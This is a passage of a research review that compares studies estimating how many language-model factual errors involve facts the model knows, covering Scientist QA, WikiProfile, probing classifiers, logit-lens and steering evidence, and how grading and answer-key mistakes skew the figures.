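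The correction also ignores that knowing one component is enough to answer the harder question. A model that knows Einstein won the prize can rule him out without knowing anything about Witten's awards, so some errors made when the model answered only one component question correctly may be known-fact errors too. All the models did worse after missing the question about the scientist to be ruled out than after missing the other one, by 2 to 32 percentage points.

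Guessing also affects the main question. When Claude at low thinking missed at least one component question, it still chose the right scientist 60% of the time, whereas a model that lacks the fact is nearly always wrong on an open question. If a missed component question had always led to the wrong scientist, Claude would have answered every component question correctly in 38% of its main-question errors instead of 61%, and the shares in the table would range from 14% to 53%.

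These shares come from questions designed as traps, and Hu and colleagues say that the shares do not measure how common such errors are in ordinary use. Gemini helped write the questions, which may partly explain its low error rate.

The researchers wrote another 1,500 questions, 500 each about athletes, musicians and buildings, and GPT-5.2 answered 93%, 90% and 83% of them correctly. In each subject, it answered both component questions correctly for 85% of the items and missed at least one for the other 75. It made 87 errors on buildings, so at least 12 of those (14%) occurred even though it answered both component questions correctly. It made fewer than 75 errors in each of the other two subjects, so all of those could have been on items with a missed component question.

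### Failing to recall a fact or failing to use it

A model that chooses Einstein after correctly reporting his Nobel Prize has not quite made an error on a known fact, because the component question is about a prize and the main question is about who fits a description. The model may have failed to recall the prize while reading the description, which would resemble the recall failures in WikiProfile, or it may have recalled the prize and drawn the wrong conclusion, which would be a reasoning error.

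To test whether the errors came from recall or comparison, Hu and colleagues repeated the main questions with both scientists' profiles in the prompt. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the high-thinking versions of Claude and DeepSeek made no errors. Claude at low thinking made five, and DeepSeek without reasoning made 99, or 3.4%. The models can therefore compare two scientists when the prompt contains the facts, so most of the original errors probably came from not recalling the deciding fact when they needed it.

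The control is not conclusive. The profiles list awards and professions in much the same words as the descriptions, so a model could find the answer by matching text. The questions also come from the profiles, so the profiles would lead a model to the listed answer even if it was wrong. However, mistakes in the answer key are unlikely to add many known-fact errors, because a model that knew the truth would usually be marked wrong on a component question too.

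In other tasks, models fail even when given the facts. In 2022, Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models sometimes get each step right but the combination wrong, which they called the "compositionality gap". *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed the gap in newer models. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test of the components, using 390 questions about dates and the order of events. A model had to answer each component question correctly and give consistent, correct answers across several wordings of each fact.

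Under this test, Qwen3-8B made no errors on 17 questions that combined two facts, but DeepHermes-3, which learned from examples of step-by-step reasoning, got 47% of 19 such questions wrong. On questions that combined six facts, all four instruction-tuned models that passed the test often enough for their error rates to be measured were wrong at least 67% of the time. Asking each component question only once, as in Scientist QA, would have raised the models' overall error rates by 2.5–9.8 percentage points, because the models did not give some of the right answers consistently.

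Yu and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B all the facts it needed for questions about invented families, places and numbers. In the 36 cases where it answered every component question correctly, it still got most of the combined questions wrong (the paper gives the error rate as 89%, but its breakdown by task adds up to 78%). The model cannot have failed to recall these facts from its parameters, since they were in the prompt. Reasoning step by step corrected 70–75% of the failures on the questions about dates. The models and samples are small, but the results show why correct answers to the component questions are not enough to classify an error as a failure of recall.

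Hu and colleagues also tested everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models suggest walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 such questions, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The prompts contain the condition that decides the answer, and there are no component questions to check whether the models know the relevant facts, so these results can't be used to calculate how often models get known facts wrong.

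### False claims in lists and long answers

A single reply often contains many facts. Researchers can take a false claim from a reply and ask the model about it in a new conversation, which turns the claim into a component question.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions, which led the models to answer first and explain afterwards. When the answer was wrong, the models supported it with false claims, much as base models kept giving false answers after a prompt that contained them. When asked about their false claims separately, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

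Those averages cover three tasks, only one of which tests facts from memory. In the other two, the model has to determine whether a number is prime and whether a list of flights connects two cities. In the memory task, it has to say whether any US senator both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the right answer is always no. GPT-4 claimed that John P. Hale, a senator from New Hampshire, had attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately where he went to college, it correctly answered Bowdoin.

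On the senator questions, GPT-4 rejected 74% of its 435 false claims. The paper reports that ChatGPT rejected 68.6% of its 153, but the count printed next to that figure gives 64%. There were no true claims, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%. Both models answered all 500 senator questions correctly when told to think step by step, but a stronger tendency to say no would have had the same effect.

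*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama 65B, an older open model, on 56 questions that ask for a list, such as which politicians were born in Boston. Only about 17% of the names it listed were right, but it correctly answered about 70% of separate questions about the same names. In another example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, then correctly gave her birthplace as Chicago when asked directly.

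The model answered correctly about 70% of all the names when asked about them singly, and that total counts the 17% that belonged on the list. If it answered correctly about all of that 17%, then another 53% of the names were wrong in the list but right when asked singly. Since 83% of the names were wrong, the model knew the relevant fact in at least 64% of its errors (53/83). That share could be as high as 84% (70/83) if the model answered none of the questions about the correct names correctly.

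Part of the gap may come from the direction of the question. The model must recall people from a city to answer a list question, but it must recall a city from a person to answer the separate question, which is the order in a typical biography. As with the reversed questions in WikiProfile, the model may never have learned the link from city to person.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also had the model revise its lists using its own answers to the separate questions. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, while the number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Almost two-thirds of the names in the revised lists were wrong.

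*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 open models with 1–12 billion parameters on 3,000 facts. It asked about each fact separately and also as part of a longer question that covered five facts and called for a prose answer. One such question asks for an account of the Punic Wars that includes the dates of the first war, the length of all three, the two powers involved, the famous Carthaginian general and the animals he brought.

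For 73–78% of the facts, the two answers were either both right or both wrong. The model got most of the rest right when asked about them separately and wrong in the longer answer. The paper does not state what share of the errors in the longer answers involved facts the model got right separately, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. About 59% of the facts in the longer answers were wrong. The model got between about an eighth and a quarter of all facts wrong there but right separately, so the share is somewhere between 21% and 42%. These errors include facts the model left out of the longer answer, which are not false claims.

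Accuracy in the longer answers fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. The model that wrote the questions may have put the best-known facts first, which could account for some of the drop. Ul Islam and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped to 24% after three wrong answers in a row, but such runs may simply be more common on obscure topics. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) likewise found that longer replies are less accurate.

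Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tried to reduce the effect of topic by using only replies that contained both supported and unsupported claims. In the smallest Qwen3 model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model still made fewer unsupported claims. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. Chakrabarti did not ask the models about each claim separately, so some of the errors that followed other errors may concern facts the models never knew.

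## Evidence from inside the model

The tests so far measure what a model knows by the text it generates, so they miss any fact the model never states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for such facts by training a classifier on the hidden states of three open models to rank possible answers. On about one in six of the questions that a model never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Whether that counts as knowledge depends on what the classifier learned to detect.

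### Ranking answers instead of generating them

Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge as the fraction of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher, counting different wordings of the right answer separately. The result depends on how they score the answers. External methods use only the model's output probabilities. One scores an answer by the probability that the model would generate it, and another by the probability that the model says yes when shown the answer and asked whether it is correct. The internal method uses the classifier's estimate that the answer is correct.

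The table shows how these methods scored six answers from Gemma-2-9B to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Internal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
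| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so it scores 3/8. The classifier ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones, so it gets all eight pairs right. It gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, but this doesn't lower its score, which depends only on the order of the answers.

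The full study used about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers chose these kinds of question because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B each gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers to every question, and another language model graded the answers. On 64% of questions, the listed answer was not among the model's answers, so the researchers added it to the candidates.

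The classifier outscored every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average relative gap over the best external method was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best external method was always to ask the model whether an answer was correct, which worked especially well for Llama. The classifier's gap over the other external methods was considerably larger for Llama than 14%.

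### From a gap to a share of errors

The 40% figure comes from comparing two ways of scoring answers, not from counting errors, so it is not a known-fact share. A model that answered every question correctly could still show a gap if its output probabilities ranked a second correct wording below some wrong answers and the classifier ranked it above them.

In the same paper, none of the model's answers was right on 56% of questions. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer but the classifier ranked it above every wrong one. Dividing 9 by 56, which the paper does not do, gives 16% of the questions the model never answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues also give a stricter count, which includes only questions where the model assigned the right answer a probability below 1%. That lowers the 9% to 7.2% and the 16% to 13%.

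The paper does not break the 9% down by model, but differences in accuracy give a rough estimate for each one. The researchers had the classifier choose the best candidate with and without the right answer added. The gain in accuracy is roughly how often the classifier chose a right answer that was missing from the samples.

| Model | Questions never answered correctly | Gain from adding the right answer | Share of never-answered questions |
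|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.8% | 9.1 points | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.1% | 11.9 points | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.2% | 3.9 points | 8% |

These shares may be slightly too high, because the gain includes some questions the model had answered correctly in another wording. The average gain is 8.3 points, not 9, perhaps because the paper's ranking scores leave out the roughly 8% of questions on which every sample was right. Gemma has the largest gap between internal and external scores but the smallest share, so the size of the gap does not reliably indicate how many errors involve known facts.

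By the same accuracy figures, the classifier ranked a right answer first on at least 14% of the questions that greedy decoding got wrong. Greedy answers were right on 21.2% of questions, and the classifier's first choice was right on 32.0% when the right answer was added to the candidates. The difference of 10.8 percentage points is 14% of the 78.8% of questions that greedy decoding got wrong. The minimum is 16% for Llama, 19% for Mistral and 6% for Gemma.

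If one right answer in 1,000 samples were enough to count as knowledge, the average share would be 29%. That test would also count more lucky guesses as knowledge. The samples included a right answer on 44% of questions, but the classifier picked one on only 24%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that guessing could explain the difference.

The never-produced answers matter most for tests that rely on generated text. The six-answer test of Simhi and colleagues and the rewording test of Kim and colleagues would probably label nearly all of these errors as ignorance. If the classifier does detect knowledge, the models know some of the facts that these tests would label as unknown.

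### Letting a classifier choose the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had already used a classifier to choose among a model's answers. They sampled 30 answers to each question and took the one the classifier rated most likely to be correct. Asked to name the town in southeast Wales that became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once. The classifier chose Blaenavon, the correct answer.

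The table gives this model's accuracy on TriviaQA for four ways of choosing an answer. The lower rows group questions by the pattern of the 30 samples.

| Questions | Greedy | Random sample | Most common sample | Classifier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly right answers | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| One wrong answer at least half the time, right answer at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
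| A right and a wrong answer about equally often | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, right answer at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |

The classifier helps most when the model shows no preference for the right answer. When the model gives one wrong answer most of the time, the classifier picks the right one in 53% of cases, compared with 15% for a random choice. The hidden states must therefore contain information about the right answer that isn't reflected in how often the model gives each answer.

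The overall gain is much smaller, partly because the classifier sometimes rejects a right answer that the model gives most of the time. Taking the most common answer would alone raise accuracy from 63% to 67%. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, using the classifier was only two points more accurate than taking the most common answer. It was equally accurate for the base version of Llama and three points less accurate for the base version of Mistral.

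The last three rows also include only questions for which at least one sampled answer was right, so they do not show what fraction of all errors a classifier could correct. Choosing among samples cannot recover an answer that the model never produces. In *Inside-Out*, using the classifier to choose from 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%.

### What the classifier may have learned

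A classifier trained on thousands of labelled answers could learn what right answers tend to look like without detecting what the model knows. For example, the Volvo question contains the word "Volvo", and other questions about manufacturers could teach a classifier that a company named in the question is often the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the full listed answer, but that filter misses partial matches such as "Volvo" in "Volvo Buses".

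The wrong candidates were the model's own answers, so they were usually plausible and of the right type. The researchers trained the classifier on 2,000 separate questions, filtered to avoid overlap with the test facts. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding, and paired each right answer with a wrong one from the same model. Otherwise the classifier might have learned to recognise questions that the model can answer, which would not help it choose between answers to one question. The researchers did not test whether this choice of training questions made a difference.

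This training could still have taught the classifier to favour probable answers. The right answer in each training pair was the model's greedy choice, and the wrong one was sampled at a temperature of 2, which produces many improbable answers. But a classifier that measured only probability would rank answers near the bottom if the model never produced them. When none of the sampled answers was right, ranking by generation probability never put an added answer first.

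Chance cannot explain the result either. The models produced more than 200 different wrong answers per question about spouses, so a random ranking would put the right answer first less than 0.5% of the time. A looser association might explain it, because the classifier could prefer a name from the right country and period even if the model had never stored the marriage. Researchers could check this by adding wrong answers that the model had also never produced, such as the spouses of similar people, and counting how often they came first.

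Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this objection in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and much less whether its answer is true. For example, a model might name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together in its training data. The internal process would then resemble the one that produces a correct answer about Obama.

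To find errors driven by an association, researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt. They counted an error as an association error if the block changed the model's prediction more than it did for the average right answer. In a test on 12,293 facts, association errors made up 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors and 14% of Mistral-7B's. Classifiers ranked Llama's right answers above its other errors 91–93% of the time, but above its association errors only 58–69% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

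Part of that difference comes from the selection procedure, which picks out errors that depend on the subject at least as strongly as right answers do. The association errors also resembled right answers when Cheang and colleagues disrupted parts of the computation that they had not used to sort the errors. They did not test whether the model knew the right answers, so an association error may be either a known-fact error or an ignorance error.

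Their result weakens claims that a classifier can tell true answers from false ones in general. Orgad and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on one task rarely beat a simple measure of the model's certainty on another, except when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. The rankings in *Inside-Out* are less exposed to this problem because all the candidates answer the same question, so a general signal that the model recognises the subject would be much the same for each. The classifier might still be measuring how strongly the model associates each candidate with the subject.

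### Right answers that appear in earlier layers

The logit lens is a technique that provides internal evidence without a trained classifier. A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates the hidden states, and only the last layer's state determines the next token. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's state to show which token would have ranked highest if the model had stopped there.

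Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, used it on the 32-layer Llama-2-7B-chat. They asked for the same fact in several wordings and kept the facts that the model got right in one wording and wrong in another. Llama completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. When they asked what Barrow's professional field was, Llama's answer was that the field was not clear from the biographical information, although the prompt contained no biographical information.

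When recall failed, the first token of the right answer ranked highest in intermediate layers in 31% of cases, compared with 78% when recall succeeded. It ranked in the top five in 57% of failures and 93% of successes. For each kind of fact, the researchers used the single layer where the token ranked that high most often, then averaged over all kinds. The right token may therefore have ranked highest at some layer in more than 31% of failures.

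All of these failures count as known-fact errors under a test that requires only one right answer, so the 31% is not the share of failures that involve known facts. The figure suggests that such errors arise in at least two ways. Sometimes the right answer emerges in the middle of the network and later layers suppress it. Jiang and colleagues found that the MLP, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately, contributes most to this suppression. More often, the right answer never becomes prominent under the wording that fails. The logit lens can miss information that the model stores in another form, so a low rank in every layer is only weak evidence that a model lacks a fact.

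A high rank is not proof of knowledge either, because some questions ask for a continent, a language or a sport, and a common answer could rank first as a default guess. The failures also include replies that contain no false answer. In a sample of about 200 failures, only a little over half named a wrong person, place or other entity, and the rest were uncertain or irrelevant.

### Steering the model towards the right answer

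Researchers can also steer a model, which means changing its hidden states, and see whether the answer improves. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues used steering to check the labels from their six-answer test. Steering in the right direction might bring out a fact that the model knows, but no steering should supply a fact that it lacks.

The researchers averaged the model's hidden states for right answers and for wrong answers, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction of the push. They then added a multiple of this difference at 48 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, while the model answered new questions. They built one direction from errors on facts the model knew and another from errors on facts it didn't know, and tested each on errors of the same kind, using at most 200 errors per run.

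On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of known-fact errors and 5–7% of ignorance errors, depending on the model and the prompt. In all 12 combinations, the rate for known-fact errors was 1.8 to 4.5 times as high. The labels therefore capture a real difference, but part of it may be that answers in the known-fact group are easier to change, since the model had answered all of those questions correctly under another prompt. The steering directions may also differ in quality.

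Steering failed to correct about four-fifths or more of the known-fact errors, although the model had answered each of those questions correctly six times out of six. Failed steering is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

The 5–7% correction rate for ignorance errors could also mean that a much larger share of them involve known facts. For Llama-3.1-8B under realistic prompts, steering corrected 15.8% of known-fact errors and 4.9% of ignorance errors. Some of these corrections are probably luck. But if none were, and steering worked equally well on known facts in both groups, about 31% of the supposed ignorance errors would involve known facts, and Llama's known-fact share on TriviaQA would rise from 10% to 38%.

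That 38% is not a reliable estimate. Lucky corrections would make it too high, and it would be too low if steering works less well on facts that a model missed in all six attempts, which seems likely. Simhi and colleagues conclude from the steering results that researchers need better ways to detect what a model knows.

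## Why the published figures disagree

The steering results put Llama-3.1-8B's known-fact share on TriviaQA somewhere between 10% and 38%. Across all the studies, the share ranges from 4% to 93%. The table compares the main results. Several of its shares are calculated from counts published in papers that don't report the shares themselves.

| Study | Models | Questions | Test of knowledge | What is divided by what | Result |
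|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | Three open models, 7–9 billion parameters | TriviaQA, Natural Questions | Six right answers out of six | Known facts missed under mild prompts ÷ known facts | 3.7–13.9% |
| Simhi and colleagues | The same | The same | The same | Known facts missed under realistic prompts ÷ all errors | 4–10% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B | TriviaQA, SimpleQA | One right answer under any wording | Recovered errors ÷ all errors | 62% |
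| Calderon and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro | WikiProfile | Right answer when shown the original text | Encoded facts not recalled ÷ all facts not recalled | 88–93% without thinking, 75–87% with it |
| Sok and colleagues | 16 open models | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions | Right answer when given its first token | Corrected errors ÷ all errors | 22–49% |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT | Scientist QA | Both component questions right | Errors with both right ÷ all errors | 36–80% |
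| Gekhman and colleagues | Three open models, 7–9 billion parameters | Spouses, manufacturers, record labels, authors | Internal classifier ranks a right answer first | Such questions ÷ questions never answered correctly | 16% |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Llama 65B | Lists of people | Right answer to a separate question | Wrong names the model gets right separately ÷ all wrong names | 64–84% |
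| ul Islam and colleagues | 16 open models | Five facts in one long answer | Right answer to a separate question | Facts right only separately ÷ facts wrong in the long answer | 21–42% |

### From 10% to 62%

The largest disagreement involves Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. The six-answer test gives a share of 10%, while the any-wording test gives 62% for a pool that includes the same model and question set. The two studies also differ in how they treat partly known facts, how they chose the errors, and which other models and questions they included.

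Partly known facts explain little of the disagreement. Simhi and colleagues set aside 816 of them. If those facts counted as known and Llama missed half of them, the share of known facts it gets wrong would rise from 10% to about 14%.

Kim and colleagues do not separate the results for Llama from those for Gemma, but this pooling can explain only a limited amount. If each model made half of the errors, Llama would have recovered at least 24% of its errors even if Gemma recovered all of its own. Adding SimpleQA probably lowered the pooled figure, because OpenAI wrote its questions to be difficult. If half of the errors came from SimpleQA and the models recovered 45% of those, they would have recovered 79% of the TriviaQA errors.

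The effect of the choice of errors is harder to assess because Kim and colleagues used a controlled set of questions. Sok and colleagues had the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B reason step by step 16 times about each question it had missed, and it gave at least one right answer for 59% of them. None of these errors came from SimpleQA or Gemma, and the questions were not picked to fit particular labels. A test that requires only one right answer can therefore give a share close to 62% on an ordinary set of errors. The comparison is inexact because reasoning may help more than rewording, and two of the three question sets are different. Still, the looser test probably accounts for most of the gap.

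The same study's data can be used to compare different tests on the same errors. The table uses errors on answers of two or more tokens, 4,628 from the smaller Llama model and 3,058 from the larger one.

| What counts as knowing the fact | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The first token corrects the error and was already a likely choice | 23% | 21% |
| The first token corrects the error and one of 16 reasoned replies is right | 36% | 29% |
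| One of the model's own likely first tokens leads to a right answer | 41% | 37% |
| The first token corrects the error | 46% | 47% |
| One of 16 reasoned replies is right | 59% | 47% |

Changing only the test moves the smaller model's share from 23% to 59%. It also changes the gap between the models, from none when they are given the first token to 12 points when they reason.

The tests behind the 10% and the 62% also count largely different errors. Llama's median success rate on the questions it recovered in the any-wording study was only 13%, far too low to pass the six-answer test. If attempts were independent, 57% of questions with that success rate would give a mix of right and wrong answers in six attempts. For 62% of Llama's TriviaQA errors to be recoverable, about 4,500 errors beyond the 825 known-fact errors would have to be recoverable too. Those errors would produce roughly 2,600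 mixed results, but Simhi and colleagues found only 816.

The figures surely disagree partly because answers to a single wording repeat one another much more than answers to different wordings do, and five of the six answers are low-temperature samples from the same prompt. Kim and colleagues may also have chosen errors that are easier to recover than TriviaQA errors in general. Their published figures do not show how much each explanation contributes.

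### Other choices that change the result

Even within one study, models can rank in opposite orders on the error rate for known facts and the share of all errors that involve known facts. At low thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong scientist in 2.0% of the items where it answered both component questions correctly, compared with 19.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But such items made up 78% of Gemini's errors and 61% of Claude's.

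Counting whole facts instead of single answers also raises the share. In WikiProfile, GPT-5's share is 88% when failing one of four questions counts as failing the fact, but about 60% when the model has to fail in both directions.

The choice of questions also has a large effect. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared *Scientist QA*, a set of traps, with more ordinary questions. On TriviaQA, models also failed closed-book tests of the relevant knowledge for 85% of errors, so at most 15% of errors involved known facts. On Scientist QA, the paper attributed 43% of errors to a lack of knowledge. That share fell to 15% when only items whose facts had passed an earlier test were kept. According to the paper, its measurements do not share a common scale across question sets, so the fall from 43% to 15% within Scientist QA is more reliable than the comparison with TriviaQA.

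Studies also differ in how they count refusals. Simhi and colleagues count any reply without the listed answer as an error, including refusals. Tan and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues leave refusals out, although in WikiProfile all the replies left out make up less than 5% of the total. The choice matters most when the prompt invites the model to abstain. In Kim and colleagues' results, the share is either 64% or 94%, depending on how refusals are counted.

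No single correction can make results with and without thinking comparable. More thinking lowered GPT-5's share in WikiProfile by 13 points and Claude's on Scientist QA by 24, but it slightly raised Gemini's on Scientist QA.

### Differences between models that remain

It is easier to correct for how much a model knows. Excluding partly known facts, Llama-3.1-8B knew 68% of the facts in TriviaQA. The share formula gives the share each model in WikiProfile would have if it also knew 68% of the facts, kept its error rate on known facts and missed all the others.

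| Model, without thinking | Error rate on encoded facts | Share in WikiProfile | Share if it knew 68% of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 94% | 14% | 67% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 76% | 36% | 62% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63% | 53% | 58% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 53% | 63% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 88% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26% | 93% | 36% |

At equal knowledge, the order reverses completely, with the smallest Gemma model having the highest share and Gemini 3 Pro the lowest. With thinking on, Gemini 3 Pro's adjusted share would be about 19%, which is much closer to Llama's 10% on TriviaQA than the share calculated from its published counts. These are rough estimates, because harder questions would probably raise the error rates too.

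The fall in the error rate as models grow is a more reliable result than the rise in the share, because it appears in both the Gemma 3 family and the Llama models that Sok and colleagues tested, despite the different criteria. The share rises with size in WikiProfile, stays level when models receive the first token, and falls from the smaller Llama model to the larger one when they reason.

Tan and colleagues found that as models grow, repeated errors stay about level or increase, while varying errors become much rarer. This seems to contradict the WikiProfile results. If a repeated error meant that the model lacked the fact, ignorance would cause a growing fraction of errors in larger models, but Calderon and colleagues found that this fraction shrinks.

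A model can repeat a wrong answer to one wording of a question and still know the fact. Most of GPT-5's recall failures in WikiProfile occurred when the question was asked in one direction but not the other. Suppose a model always names the wrong band when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk, but always names the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis first played. Tan and colleagues would count this as a repeated error, and Calderon and colleagues would count it as a recall failure, so both findings can be true. Running the WikiProfile encoding tasks on repeated errors from models of several sizes would show how often those errors are also recall failures.

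Some differences between model families also remain. Gemma-2-9B knew about as many facts as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under the six-answer test, but had a lower error rate under every mild prompt and on both question sets. Under realistic prompts, it missed about 30% fewer of its known facts than Llama did. Gemma is also the largest of the three models, so its advantage may come partly from size.

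Comparisons between commercial model families are less reliable. Gemini 3 Pro missed fewer encoded facts than GPT-5 (26% against 35%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 on Scientist QA. But Google's Gemini models generated the questions for WikiProfile and helped generate those for Scientist QA, which could favour models from the same family.

### Right answers marked wrong

In August 2026, *Knowing but Not Saying* showed that grading can badly distort a count of lost or inaccessible facts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions, with target replies that gave the correct option and an explanation. They tested the model before and after on a subset of TriviaQA, using open-ended and multiple-choice questions about the same facts. Its exact-match score on the open-ended questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but its multiple-choice accuracy barely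 changed.

They then examined 300 TriviaQA questions that the model had answered correctly before the training and incorrectly afterwards, as scored by exact match. In 77.3% of these cases, the problem was the format or length of the reply. The rest included wrong names, refusals and valid answers that did not match the listed wording. Labels from a separate language model matched these labels 97.3% of the time.

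A prompt with four solved examples recovered 270 of the 300 answers (90%). Only 232 had a format or length problem, so the examples must also have corrected at least 38 of the other 68. Some of those could be known-fact errors. But a study that treated all 300 as known-fact errors, because the model had once answered them correctly, would mostly be counting format and length problems.

The results are similar with partial credit. The study also reports a word-overlap score, based on how many words a reply shares with the listed answer. For Llama on the full question set, this score fell by 14 points while exact match fell by 21. For Qwen2.5-3B, the same training cut exact match from 30.6% to 1.0%, but the word-overlap score was still 13.6% afterwards.

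Grading mistakes can raise or lower the known-fact share. If a grader rejected a random 1% of right answers in the second step of Simhi and colleagues' procedure, it would add about 150 false errors to the 825 on Llama's known TriviaQA facts. Llama's share would rise from 10.1% to 11.7%. But if the grader rejects the same correct wording every time, it marks all six attempts wrong and the fact counts as unknown. This adds a false ignorance error, which lowers the share.

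Language-model graders avoid many problems with wording, though their accuracy varies. Tan and colleagues found one disagreement with a human in 300 replies, and Sok and colleagues found 14 in 200. The 98.2% agreement in WikiProfile is between two language models, which could make the same mistakes. The effect on the share depends on whether grading mistakes are more common among known facts or unknown ones, which none of these overall figures shows.

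### Wrong answers in the key

Mistakes in the answer key account for a larger share of recorded errors as models improve. Suppose 2% of the listed answers are wrong, and a model is marked wrong on those questions for giving the true answer. Those questions make up 5% of the recorded errors for a model that misses 40% of the questions, but 40% for a model that misses only 5%.

WikiProfile shows this concentration. Calderon and colleagues checked by hand 237 facts that had caused trouble for each of the four strongest models. They discarded 43 as faulty, which was 18% of the facts they checked but less than 2% of the whole set.

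The effect on the share depends on the kind of fault. When the listed answer is false and the model always gives the true one, the strict test counts the fact as unknown to the model. In WikiProfile, the model would probably fail the encoding tasks too. If 21 facts, 1% of the total, had false listed answers and accounted for 21 of Gemini 3 Pro's roughly 34 encoding failures, its true share with thinking would be 95%, not 87%.

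Ambiguous questions tend to have the opposite effect. Two actresses have played the mother in *Lost in Space*, for example, so a model may give the listed answer under one prompt and an equally good one under another. This looks like an error on a known fact, although neither answer is wrong. If 21 of Gemini 3 Pro's recall failures came from ambiguous questions, its true share would be 86%, almost the same as the share calculated from the published counts.

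When the listed answer is false, more lenient tests can also make the model appear to know it. Under the any-wording test, the error counts as recovered if the model gives the false answer even once. With the first-token method, the hint points towards the false answer.

### Subject area

Most of the evidence concerns general knowledge, and results vary a good deal even within that area. Under realistic prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on known facts was twice as high on Natural Questions as on TriviaQA, but the share was only half as high because the model knew fewer of the facts. If it had known 68% of the facts in both sets, the share would have been about 19% on Natural Questions and 10% on TriviaQA.

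Quiz writers and people searching Google ask different kinds of question, so that gap does not necessarily reflect a difference in subject. Ambiguous queries may also contribute. Simhi and colleagues excluded Natural Questions items that listed more than one answer, but did not exclude items with several valid answers when only one was listed.

The task can affect the figures more than the topic does. *When the Wrong Key Wins* also examined GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and attributed 47% of the errors on it to distraction by the context and 41% to missing or unstable knowledge. Its test for GSM8K checks steps of a calculation, so these figures are weak evidence of whether models recall mathematical facts better than trivia.

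Results from trivia don't necessarily apply to medicine or law, where a model may differ in how much it knows and how reliably it recalls it. A study would have to measure both knowledge and recall in the same model, ideally by asking about each medical fact on its own and then in a realistic case.

The audit by Kim and colleagues includes two benchmarks for professional fields, MedHallu for medicine and PHANTOM for finance. According to the audit, both conclude that correcting errors at least partly requires new knowledge, and neither tests whether errors persist when the prompt changes. PHANTOM asks about long financial documents, so the relevant facts may be in the prompt, and a closed-book test of knowledge would measure something different.

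### What a comparable study needs to report

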